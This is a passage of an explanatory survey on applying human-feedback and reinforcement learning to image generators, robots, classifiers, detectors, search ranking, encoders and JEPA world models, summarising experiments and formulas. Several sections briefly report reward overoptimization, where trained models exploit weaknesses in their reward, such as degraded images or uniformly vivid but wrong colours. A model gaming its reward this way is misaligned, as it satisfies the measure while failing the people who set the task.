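| Reward in training | KL penalty | Score on that task, before and after | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
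|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects and layout | No | 63% to 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects and layout | Yes | 63% to 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Spelling on signs | No | 59% to 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling on signs | Yes | 59% to 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 to 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 to 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The last two columns are automatic scores on a separate set of prompts. In the first two tasks, training without a KL penalty made the pictures much worse in ways that the reward didn't measure. With PickScore, image quality held up without the penalty, but every picture came out in the same style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The scores in the table don't measure this loss of variety, because each is calculated from one picture at a time.

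With the penalty, training took longer but reached almost the same reward without these losses. The team concluded that the penalty helps more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues had found no such advantage for language models. The team evaluated the images with automatic scores, not human raters. ImageReward was trained on human judgements similar to PickScore's, so the rise in its score after PickScore training is weak evidence that people would prefer the pictures.

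### Images and video in 2026

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses human judgements to compare three ways of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore: GRPO-Guard, DiffusionNFT and a new method. Eight people judged randomly generated pictures for 30 prompts on quality, beauty and how well they matched the prompt, without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the new method's pictures 51.4% of the time, GRPO-Guard's 29.4% and DiffusionNFT's 19.2%.

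The paper also includes sample pictures so readers can check for signs of overoptimization, such as excessively strong colours and repeated patterns. It treats the human result as evidence that the higher rewards reflected better pictures. This evidence is only partly convincing because the panel didn't judge pictures from the original model, so the new method could have done the least damage of the three without improving on that model.

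Generated images can score high and still have visible faults. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists an average ImageReward score of 1.46 for DiffusionNFT, compared with 1.28 for Flow-GRPO and 0.87 for the original model. The paper also reports that DiffusionNFT tends to leave backgrounds white, and that a KL penalty that adapts during training reduces this while keeping the scores high.

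Much of the recent work is on making Flow-GRPO more efficient or harder to exploit. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids adding noise at each step and so keeps the flow model's faster sampling. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) addresses the problem that a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. *GARDO* (2025) uses extra reward models to estimate when the main one is unreliable, so the method depends on those extra models, as noted in the paper.

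Video is more demanding than still images because each example contains many frames and the motion has to look right too. Reward models for video can also favour a visual style that nobody requested, according to *Diffusion-DRF* (2026). The paper instead takes its reward from a general vision-language model that stays unchanged during training. *CoRe* (2026) proposes updating the reward models along with the video generator, much as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari games.

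*Diffusion-DRF* also uses the fact that a picture, unlike text, can change by a tiny amount. A program can therefore calculate how each change would affect the score and pass that information back through the generator, which removes the need to learn by trial and error. But the calculation has to go back through the denoising steps, and Fan and colleagues rejected this approach for large pictures because it used a lot of memory and could become unstable.

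### What is harder with robots

The simulated robots of 2017 could fall over thousands of times without damage. A real arm can't be sped up like a simulation, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. A policy that tries random movements may crush what it picks up, damage the arm or hit a person.

Raters also have to watch a video of each attempt. Collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), while the 2017 contractors made 5,500 comparisons of Atari clips in about five hours.

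The reward model has to infer from pixels why a person preferred one video to another. Suppose someone compares two videos of a robot picking up a bag of chips and prefers the one where it grips the edge, because squeezing the middle breaks the chips. The videos differ in where the gripper closes, but also in the angle of the arm, the shadows and the position of the bag. A network trained on a few dozen comparisons can easily learn to reward one of these other differences instead. Text reward models have the same problem, but developers can train them on far more comparisons.

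### Learning what to look at before learning the reward

Tian and colleagues proposed a method called representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL), which uses the human judgements only to decide what the robot should notice. It starts with a pretrained vision network that turns each frame of a video into an embedding. A person ranks three videos, i, j and k, by how well they like them. If j comes closer to i in that ranking than k does, then j's embeddings should also be closer to i's. Training uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with distances, d, in place of scores:

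P(j is closer to i than k is) = e^(−d(i, j)) / ( e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)) )

The program measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames in the way that gives the lowest total difference between the frames' embeddings. This technique, called optimal transport, can match two videos of the same movement even if the robot moved faster in one of them.

The program computes the reward without another network. It matches the frames of the robot's video with those of a video that the person liked, and each frame's reward is the negative of its difference from its matching frames. The robot therefore gets more reward when its video looks more like the preferred one, but only in features that the learned embeddings represent.

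The team first tested RAPL in simulation, using a formula in place of a human. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the robot trained using RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the result with the true reward. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings led to a success rate of no more than about 10%, and doubling its data helped only slightly. The ordinary model had focused on the arm and the background, whereas RAPL's network focused on the objects and the goal.

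| Simulated rankings given to RAPL | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 45% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 150 | about 70% |

The learned reward also worked for a different make of robot arm without any new rankings, presumably because it depended little on what the arm looked like. The comparison with ordinary reward models somewhat favours RAPL, though, because its reward also used ten expert videos to match against, while the ordinary reward model had only the rankings. The policies in these simulations also received the exact positions of the objects, so they didn't have to find them in the images.

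The tests on a real arm used human rankings. The robot had to pick up a cup by its handle, place a fork in a bowl without touching the tines, and pick up a bag of chips by the edge. For each task, the team trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of both good and bad ways to do it, recorded the policy's attempts, and asked the user for 20 rankings. The team then used RAPL to rank more of the attempts, producing 200 artificial rankings, and trained the policy on these with DPO.

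The user judged the robot's behaviour in 15 new arrangements of each task. These are the shares judged good:

| Task | Before | 100 human rankings | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Ordinary reward model, 20 | Ordinary reward model, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On average, RAPL with 20 rankings did as well as training directly on 100. The ordinary reward model with 20 rankings did not improve average performance. With only 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials, so the table doesn't show that RAPL beats human labels on the cup or the chips. RAPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model with the same data is much larger, at four to eight trials per task.

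Tian and colleagues used reinforcement learning without human feedback in their simulation experiments. For the real arm, they applied DPO to human feedback instead of using reinforcement learning, because realistic simulators are often impractical, particularly for objects that bend or crumple, and reinforcement learning in the real world is still an open research problem.

### Models that turn instructions into movements

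Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output movements for a robot. Google's RT-2 (2023) is an early example. Developers start with models already trained on images and text, then train them to imitate recordings of people operating robots. The resulting models have the usual limits of imitation learning, so developers have begun to add a stage in which the model learns from its own attempts.

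The signal in that stage is often just whether the task succeeded. SimpleVLA-RL (2025) runs the model in a simulator, gives it a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and updates it with a version of GRPO. This is reinforcement learning without human feedback, since the simulator checks whether the task was completed. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π*0.6 (2025) on real attempts labelled as successes or failures, and on corrections by operators who took control when the robot was making a mistake.

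Under a strict definition, RLHF needs people's judgements, a reward learned from them, and reinforcement learning on that reward. A success label from a simulator doesn't qualify, because it isn't a person's judgement. A correction usually serves as one more demonstration to imitate, so a model that only copies corrections is doing imitation learning. If people label the attempts and the model learns to predict those labels and uses them to improve, the method comes close to RLHF. However, a success label can't express a preference between two attempts that both worked, such as the two ways of picking up the chips. Kaufmann and colleagues' broader definition also includes corrections, as long as they guide reinforcement learning.

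### Feedback from people working beside a robot

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) also use a broad definition in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They searched for research on robots that learn from people while working with them, found 199 records from 2020 to 2025, and kept the 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot.

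The feedback in these studies included preferences, ratings, corrections, demonstrations and signals from brain-computer interfaces. Human feedback was rarely enough by itself, so developers generally trained the robot in simulation first, sometimes with artificial feedback, and then used people's responses to refine the result. Most of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones didn't recruit the kind of people who would use the robots. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

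Coroiu and colleagues then tested whether the timing of feedback matters. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates in a workshop while a robot carried them back and forth. They could answer the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group answered whenever they wanted. The other group saw the question after every third crate the robot took away.

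People who were prompted gave about nine answers each, compared with five from people who volunteered them, and didn't report a higher mental load. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. The volunteered answers were a much better match for a questionnaire that everyone filled in afterwards about how safe they had felt. A person asked at a fixed time may respond to what the robot is doing at that moment, even if it came too close a minute earlier.

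Other explanations are possible. The prompts appeared just as the robot had finished a task, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" to avoid a collision. The participants were staff at a German research institute rather than factory workers. The experiment didn't train a robot on the answers, so it shows that one set of labels contained more information about people's feelings, but not that a robot would learn better from it. Four further participants gave no feedback and were left out of the analysis, which is a drawback of relying on volunteers.

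These results are a reason not to read too much into the number of labels. The chatbots and image generators in earlier experiments learned from people who were paid to judge or chose to, and who had nothing else to do at the time. Someone working beside a robot has another job to finish and might be hit by the robot.

### Cost, probabilities and safety

Feedback on pictures takes less effort to gather partly because it can be reused. Pick-a-Pic's comparisons can train a reward model for any generator that takes written prompts, and most experiments since 2023 have used such ready-made reward models without collecting new judgements. *HERO* (2024) is an exception, since it collects feedback during training, but it is designed to need as little as possible. A ranking of ways for a robot to pick up a cup has far fewer uses, although RAPL's transfer between two robot arms suggests that some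 of this feedback can be reused.

The difficulty of calculating an output's probability depends on how the model produces the output, not on whether it is a picture or a movement. In RAPL's tests on a real robot arm, the policy was a diffusion model that turned random noise into a planned movement, so the exact probability of a whole movement was as hard to calculate as that of a picture. RT-2 produces movements as tokens, so their probabilities are as easy to calculate as a language model's. Many simpler robot policies sample each movement from a normal distribution, the same kind of distribution that DDPO uses for a single denoising step.

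Image generators and robots differ most in how freely they can explore. An image generator can try almost anything during training because a developer can delete a bad picture. A robot can explore freely only in simulation, and what it learns there may not hold for real objects. DPO avoids exploration during training, but the robot still has to make the recorded attempts beforehand, and raters can compare only the kinds of behaviour those attempts contain. Tian and colleagues deliberately included several ways of doing each task in their demonstrations. If every operator had squeezed the middle of the bag, the user would probably have had no better attempt to prefer.

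## Classifiers, ranking systems and encoders

Many models return a label, a ranked list or an embedding rather than a reply, a picture or a movement. Whether human feedback can train them depends on what people can judge about the output and what training can change. Classifiers seem the easiest case, because people can judge a label and the model gives each label a probability that training can adjust.

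### Training a classifier by reward

A classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal returns a probability for each kind. This makes it a policy, with the photograph as the state and the label as the action. Each episode ends after one action, and the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) use this one-step case to introduce reinforcement learning.

Suppose a program draws a label from these probabilities and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is then p, the probability of the right label. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p, written ∇p, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises p fastest. Supervised learning minimises −log p, so it follows the gradient of log p. The two are related by

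∇p = p · ∇log p

For any one photograph, the average reinforcement learning update therefore points in the same direction as the supervised update but is only p times as large, where p is the probability the classifier gives the right label. If p is 0.1, the update is a tenth of the size. A classifier with 1,000 labels that starts by guessing has a p of about 0.001, so its first updates are about a thousandth of the size.

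A higher learning rate can't correct this, because the factor differs between photographs. The update is weakest on those the classifier gets most wrong. GRPO reduces the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is √(p(1 − p)). These are the average sizes of the updates for one photograph, with the supervised update as 1:

| Probability of the right label | Supervised learning | Reward of 1 or 0 | GRPO with large groups |
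|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |

GRPO is still weak on hard photographs, and it puts extra weight on those the classifier nearly always gets right.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives these weights, also tests the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Basic reinforcement learning made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with very many sampled labels per photograph, while supervised learning steadily improved the same kind of network. The paper's own method averages the updates over only the correct samples instead of all of them, and with enough samples it closely matched supervised learning. The method is useful for problems where supervised learning is impossible, but for a classifier it takes more computation to get the same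 result.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) does the calculation in the other direction, for language models. It shows that ordinary next-token training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for the right token, where p is the probability the model gave it, and 0 for every other token. A right token that the model gave a low probability earns a large reward, which cancels the factor of p.

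Classifiers don't need sampling. With ten labels, a program can multiply each label's probability by its reward, add up the results and calculate the gradient of the total exactly. This works even if some mistakes are worse than others, as when a missed tumour matters more than a false alarm.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Asking people to approve or reject a classifier's guesses also wastes their time. Naming the right label out of ten equally likely ones provides about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). A yes or no provides at most 1 bit, and only if both answers are equally likely. If the classifier's guess is right one time in ten, a yes or no provides 0.47 bits on average. Choosing the better of two labels also provides at most 1 bit. Somebody who can tell that a photograph doesn't show a wolf can often say that it shows a husky, so it makes more sense to ask for the label.

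A program that classifies one example after another can make more mistakes if it learns only whether each guess was right than if it sees the right label. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that with K possible labels its error rate need be no more than 8 · K · log K times as high, provided that one of the rules it is choosing between is always correct. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) shows that in the worst cases the number of mistakes grows by a factor of about K, even if the program can guess at random. These are limits for the hardest problems, so the increase in practice may be much smaller.

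Sometimes developers can get only yes-or-no feedback. For example, when a photo app suggests a name for a face, the only feedback may be that the user rejected the name.

### Rewards for a whole set of answers

Reinforcement learning is more useful when a model gives many answers at once and they have to be judged together. An object detector, for example, has to draw a box around every object in a photograph and label it. There are far too many possible sets of boxes to list, and a box that would be correct by itself is a mistake if another box already covers the same object.

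In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate correct answers, then improved them with reinforcement learning. Their object detector outputs each box as a short sequence of tokens that give its position, its label and the model's confidence. For each photograph, the program samples two complete sets of boxes and calculates a reward for each. The reward is the number of objects found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Training makes the first set more likely if its reward is higher than the second's, and less likely if it is lower.

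The team used the same approach for three other tasks, including panoptic segmentation, in which the model assigns every pixel to a category and, where relevant, to a particular object.

| Task | What the reward measured | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Objects found, minus duplicates | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Panoptic segmentation | Overlap with the correct regions, minus false ones | 43.1 | 46.1 |
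| Colouring grey photographs | Vividness and variety of colour | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Captioning | Similarity to captions written by people | 120.0 | 134.5 |

Each task is scored on its own scale. The detection score, mean average precision, also depends on the model's confidence in each box, which the team trained with a supervised loss, so that result is not due to reinforcement learning alone. The effect of reinforcement learning is clearer in a version trained only to find more objects, which raised the average share found from 54.4% to 68.4%. An earlier detector of about the same size, whose designers added fake boxes to its training data to make it predict more objects, scored 47.1 for mean average precision.

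The colouring result is harder to interpret because the reward used in training was also the test score. The share of vivid pixels rose from 46% to 97%, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a colour suits the object, so a purple lawn could score as well as a green one. Pinto and colleagues published sample pictures but no human ratings of them, and warned that a model may exploit weaknesses in its reward.

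All four models produce their output one token at a time, as a language model does. The captioner and the colouring model are clearly generative. The detector and the segmentation model do work usually associated with classifiers, but a program can sample several answers from them and show each one on the photograph. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can improve recognition in models built like generators, but they don't show that it helps a model that returns a single fixed answer.

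Later detectors follow the same pattern. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) applies GRPO after supervised training to a model that writes boxes as tokens. *Robust Object Detection for Autonomous Driving via Curriculum-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO improved accuracy at locating objects from a description by 2.1% to 3.1% over supervised training alone. *Visual-RFT* (2025) extends the approach to classification from a few examples, using vision-language models that write their answers as text. If such a model reasons in words before naming the label, there are too many possible chains of reasoning to list, so sampling is necessary again.

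A single reward for a whole set of boxes gives little information about which ones were good. *Detect Anything in Graphic Design* (2026) splits it into a separate reward for each element, which worked better than plain GRPO. Several methods designed for written reasoning did not outperform it. One of them gave extra weight to the tokens predicted with the least confidence, which in a detector are often the last digits of a coordinate and hardly affect the result.

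Reinforcement learning can also fail to help. In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026), a separate agent adjusts the boxes drawn by an existing detector. The agent slightly increased the share of successful detections, but no version beat the detector's average precision. With one badly chosen combination of rewards, the agent kept moving boxes in the largest steps available, and precision fell from 0.490 to 0.035. The agent may have had little to add because it relied on the detector's representation of the image, whereas Pinto and colleagues retrained the detector itself.

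A program calculated these detectors' rewards by comparing their boxes with correct ones that people had already drawn, much as a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. None of the detectors therefore learned from people's preferences.

### Clicks as comparisons

Search engines began learning from people's choices long before chatbots did. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) pointed out that users rarely agree to rate results, but their clicks reveal a lot and are very easy to record.

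In his example, someone searches for "support vector machine", a type of learning algorithm, and clicks on the first, third and seventh links. The clicks show only that these links looked more promising than others the person had seen, not that the pages were good. If the person read the list from the top, they saw the second link and passed over it before clicking on the third. They therefore probably preferred the third link to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The search provides these five comparisons without anyone answering a question, though the first click adds none because there was no link above it.

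Joachims did not treat each click as a vote for the page, because people are less likely to click on a link further down the list, however relevant it is, and almost nobody will see a link in ten-thousandth place. This is called position bias. In an earlier experiment with about 1,400 searches for each of three ranking methods, the average position of the links people clicked was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3, although people judged the methods to be very different in quality. The averages were similar because users picked the best of whatever appeared near the top.

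His system gives each page a score, s, by adding up weighted features such as how well its title matches the search and where other search engines rank it. For each comparison, the loss is

max( 0, 1 − (s_clicked − s_skipped) )

Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss depends only on the difference between two scores, but it reaches zero once the clicked page is one point ahead, so widening the gap further does not reduce it.

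Comparing only links that the user has probably seen removes much of the position bias, but every comparison then favours a lower link over a higher one, so a system could satisfy them all by reversing each list of results. For each clicked page, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons that ranked it above other pages chosen at random. These comparisons kept the new ranking fairly close to the original, as the KL penalty keeps a language model close to its original version.

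About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Joachims's search engine for everyday searches, and it learned from 260 of them. To test it, he merged its results with Google's into a single list that drew almost equally from the top of both, without showing which engine had found which link. In 88 searches, people clicked on more of the new system's links 29 times and more of Google's 13 times. The rest were ties or had no clicks. The system also beat Microsoft's search engine and a simple combination of five engines.

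The users were a small group with similar interests, and the system learned to favour websites with scientific papers. Google had to serve everyone, so the test is better evidence that clicks can adapt a ranking to a particular group than that the new system was better in general. Users also click before reading the page, so an appealing title can make a worse page win the comparison.

This ranking method uses human comparisons and a learned score but no reinforcement learning. The pages already exist, so there is no policy to train, and the program sorts them by score. In effect, the ranking system is a reward model used directly, much as in best-of-n sampling.

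Reinforcement learning could add more to a recommendation system, where a video suggested today may affect what the user wants to watch tomorrow. Like the photo app, such a system gets reactions only to what it has shown, but the problem is larger in scale. To find out whether users would like something else, the system has to show them things it predicts they will like less.

### The odd one out of three pictures

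People cannot judge an encoder's embeddings directly, but they can pick the odd one out of three pictures. Their choices indicate which embeddings should be close together. RAPL similarly used rankings of videos to determine which visual features a robot's encoder should capture.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used such answers to retrain several image encoders in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). Before retraining, the encoders were fairly good at telling similar things apart but poor at representing broad categories. One gave lizards embeddings close to those of some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

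The researchers started with a public dataset, THINGS, in which 12,340 people had given 4.7 million answers about pictures of 1,854 objects. They measured the similarity of two pictures, S, by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding up the results. The chance that people consider pictures a and b the closest pair out of a, b and c is then

e^(S_ab) / ( e^(S_ab) + e^(S_ac) + e^(S_bc) )

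This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to three. If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a lorry, the extended formula predicts that 79% of people will pick the lorry as the odd one out.

They then built a "teacher" to imitate these judgements. They started with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, and learned a linear transformation of its embeddings without changing the network itself. A penalty kept the transformation simple, to preserve what SigLIP already represented well. A separate statistical model estimated how people's answers would split on each set of three, and the teacher learned to match both these probabilities and the most popular answer. Its agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Because people disagree, the highest possible figure was about 66.7%.

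Next, the teacher labelled photographs that no one had judged. A program used the teacher's embeddings to sort more than a million ImageNet photographs into 500 groups, then repeatedly picked two photographs from one group and one from another. The teacher gave each of the three pairs a probability of being the closest. This produced 10 million labelled sets of three, and adding more brought no benefit.

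Finally, the team retrained other encoders, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher. This time training could change the whole network, with a penalty for moving its parameters away from their original values. This penalty has a similar purpose to the KL penalty but applies to the parameters instead of the outputs.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new answers from 473 people. The ranges below cover the different encoders:

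| Pictures shown | Agreement with people, before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were for broad categories, where the encoders had been weakest. The student models could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because the test compared the models with the majority's answer, which individuals often disagreed with. The models also became uncertain about the questions that people took longest to answer.

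Retraining also improved accuracy on practical tasks. When a classifier had only one labelled example of each category, using the retrained encoder improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and dataset. On photographs chosen because they fool computer models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that similarity depends on context, that judgements may differ between cultures, and that human judgements have flaws that a system shouldn't always copy.

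This method keeps several parts of RLHF. People make comparisons, a model trained to predict them labels far more examples than people could, and a penalty limits how much training can change the network. But it has no policy, no sampled behaviour and no reward. The similarity of two embeddings changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so a program can calculate the adjustments directly. A developer could add random noise to the embeddings and reward the best results, but this would replace an exact calculation with a noisy estimate. People also did not judge the students' mistakes to supply new comparisons for another round of training. In principle, the same procedure could retrain the encoder in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the family of models that includes V-JEPA.

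### Where the gains come from

The clearest example of what reinforcement learning contributed is Pinto and colleagues' captioning model, where it made good captions more likely. The model could already write excellent captions before that stage. When it wrote more than a hundred for one picture, the best was usually very good, but the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which one that was. Even the most probable of 10,000 captions was much worse on average than what the model wrote after reinforcement learning. The training used an automatic score and no human comparisons.

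Human comparisons clearly improved the teacher, since the answers about THINGS were the only new information it received. An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), also found that a linear transformation fitted to such answers made embeddings more human-like, including on other datasets. Making ImageNet models larger did not consistently have this effect.

It is harder to say how much of the students' improvement came from people, because their teacher had already been trained on millions of captioned images and they may have picked up some of SigLIP's other knowledge. On questions where a retrained encoder and an unaligned one disagreed, every participant sided with the retrained encoder more often. This suggests that the human answers mattered, at least for judgements of similarity.

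Models can also become more human-like without any such answers. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained image models partly to classify pictures and partly to represent what pictures in general look like, and varied the balance between the two. In all six comparisons with human vision, from judging how glossy a surface is to recognising distorted objects, a model trained on a mixture came closest to people. None of the six was an odd-one-out test, so the result doesn't show that a better mixture could replace the answers about THINGS.

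None of these experiments with detectors, search engines and encoders combined human comparisons with reinforcement learning, so they provide no evidence that the two together work better than either alone. This would be easiest to test with detectors, because a detector can produce several sets of boxes for the same photograph and a person can say which of two sets is more useful. Pinto and colleagues suggested using human feedback as a reward for vision models, but they computed all their rewards from formulas.

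## World models that plan instead of generating

An encoder can also be part of a system that acts. A world model predicts the state that will follow from a given state and action, so a program can use it to compare plans before carrying one out. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), these predictions are embeddings, which people can't read or watch. People can still judge what the system does, but the algorithms used to train chatbots on such judgements don't work for this kind of system.

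### Predicting embeddings instead of pictures

Predicting a video pixel by pixel works badly because the future is uncertain. As Dawid and LeCun explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a network that must give a single prediction learns to predict a blurry average of everything that might happen. If a ball on top of a ridge could roll either way, the average picture shows two faint balls.

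A JEPA predicts the embedding of the next frame instead. The encoder and the predictor can train together, so the embedding can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of the leaves behind the ball. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who proposed the architecture while at Meta, compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

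V-JEPA 2, a large model of this kind, learned from a million hours of unlabelled video, and a version that also takes actions as input can plan a robot's movements (LeCun, *World Models*, 2026 lecture). *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model that trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. Its encoder, with about 5 million parameters, turns each camera frame into an embedding. Its predictor, with about 10 million, uses recent embeddings and an action to predict the embedding of the next frame.

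LeWorldModel learns from recordings of frames and actions, with no rewards and no description of a task. The recordings don't have to show good behaviour, as long as they cover most of what can happen. Training minimises

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · R

where ẑ is the predicted embedding of the next frame, z is the actual one, and ‖ẑ − z‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. With this first term alone, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfect and useless. Researchers call this collapse. The term R prevents it by penalising embeddings that don't spread out like a normal distribution, which the program checks along 1,024 random directions. The weight λ is 0.1.

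### Choosing actions by search

This training uses no information about what people want. The user supplies the goal afterwards, as a picture. In Push-T, a standard test in which the system must push a block into a particular position, the goal is a picture of the block in that position.

The encoder turns the current frame and the goal picture into embeddings. The program then generates random sequences of actions, and the predictor computes, one step at a time, the embeddings each sequence would lead to. A sequence's score is the squared distance between its last predicted embedding and the goal's embedding, so lower is better. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the goal's were (3, 4). A sequence predicted to end at (1, 4) would score 4, and one predicted to end at (3, 3) would score 1, so the second is better.

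The program keeps the best-scoring sequences, generates similar ones, and repeats this several times. Prediction errors build up over a long plan, so the program carries out only the first few actions before observing the scene again and replanning. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of an earlier JEPA that also learned directly from images. It planned up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large pretrained encoder.

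### Why the usual algorithms don't apply

A planner like this does not sample replies. Its encoder and predictor are deterministic and output embeddings without probabilities, so PPO, GRPO, DPO and the KL penalty, which all need probabilities, cannot be applied to them.

The search draws random actions from a distribution that the program sets up for each decision and then discards, and training never shaped that distribution. A developer could train a separate policy to imitate the planner's choices and apply RLHF to that policy, but the policy would then choose the actions without a search.

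People can still watch the robot and say which of two attempts they prefer. Their comparisons could change the embeddings, the cost that the search tries to minimise, or a vector that specifies the task. Researchers have tried something like each of these, though often without people or without a JEPA.

### A learned cost

The cost is the closest equivalent to a reward, with the sign reversed. In LeWorldModel it is a distance between embeddings, and training does nothing to make this distance a good measure of progress. Two places on either side of a wall may look alike and have similar embeddings, even if the route between them is long.

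Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, trained a cost for the purpose without human labels. If one frame comes 12 steps after another in a recording, the cost of getting from the earlier frame to the later one should be about 12. The cost between frames from different recordings should be high, on the assumption that one doesn't lead quickly to the other. The cost can also depend on direction, since getting from A to B may be easier than getting back.

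| Task | LeWorldModel, using distance | Progress-JEPA, using the learned cost | Progress-JEPA, using distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 97.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 96.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Pushing a block (Push-T) | 83.6% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The learned cost helped slightly with finding a way through rooms but made pushing a block much worse. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, it still tracked general progress better than distance did. Its rank correlation with the number of steps between two frames was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for distance. Most of the extra failures came after the system had touched the block, when it had to line the block up precisely. Out of 50 attempts, about 14 failed at this stage with the learned cost and 6 with distance. Bai and Xiong suggest that distance preserves fine details of position that the learned cost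 loses. Using the learned cost far from the block and distance close to it raised success only to 77.6%.

This matters for human comparisons because a rater who says which of two frames is closer to the goal gives much the same information as the order of steps. A cost function trained on such answers could predict them very well and still produce poor plans. Similarly, with language models, a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

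Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a planner's reward on comparisons by real people. They used a car-racing game, including a harder version with potholes and other cars. They first trained a world model on recordings of the game. Someone then drove inside the world model for a few minutes, deliberately making mistakes, such as leaving the road, that do no damage there. The program cut the drives into clips and showed them to a person in pairs. The person said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which one they preferred.

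The reason a person prefers one clip affects how strongly the reward model learns from that choice. In one suggested setting, the preferred clip gets a label of 1 if the other clip was unsafe, and 0.75 if the person chose it for another reason, such as speed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the preferred clip scores 1.1 points higher, while the loss for a label of 1 keeps falling as the gap widens. Safety therefore tends to count for more than speed. The paper presents this as a theorem that the reward model will put safety first, but the proof shows only that answers about safety affect training more strongly, so the planner could still accept a small risk for a large gain in speed.

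To drive, the program tries random sequences of actions in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards, and carries out the start of the best sequence. In experiments with real users, comparisons led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. Asking users for reasons could make the driving safer, but sometimes lowered performance.

This is direct evidence that human comparisons can guide a planner. The method trains a reward model but no policy, so it is planning from human feedback rather than reinforcement learning. Unlike a JEPA, the world model has a decoder that turns each predicted state back into a picture. People need these pictures to drive inside the world model and to compare the clips.

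With a JEPA, people could compare clips from real recordings while the reward model learned from the embeddings of the same frames. Raters would then never see the imagined futures that the planner chooses between. A developer could train a separate decoder to show these futures, as LeCun (2024) mentions for V-JEPA in *Objective-Driven AI*, but raters would rely on the decoder to show everything that mattered.

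### A vector that stands for the task

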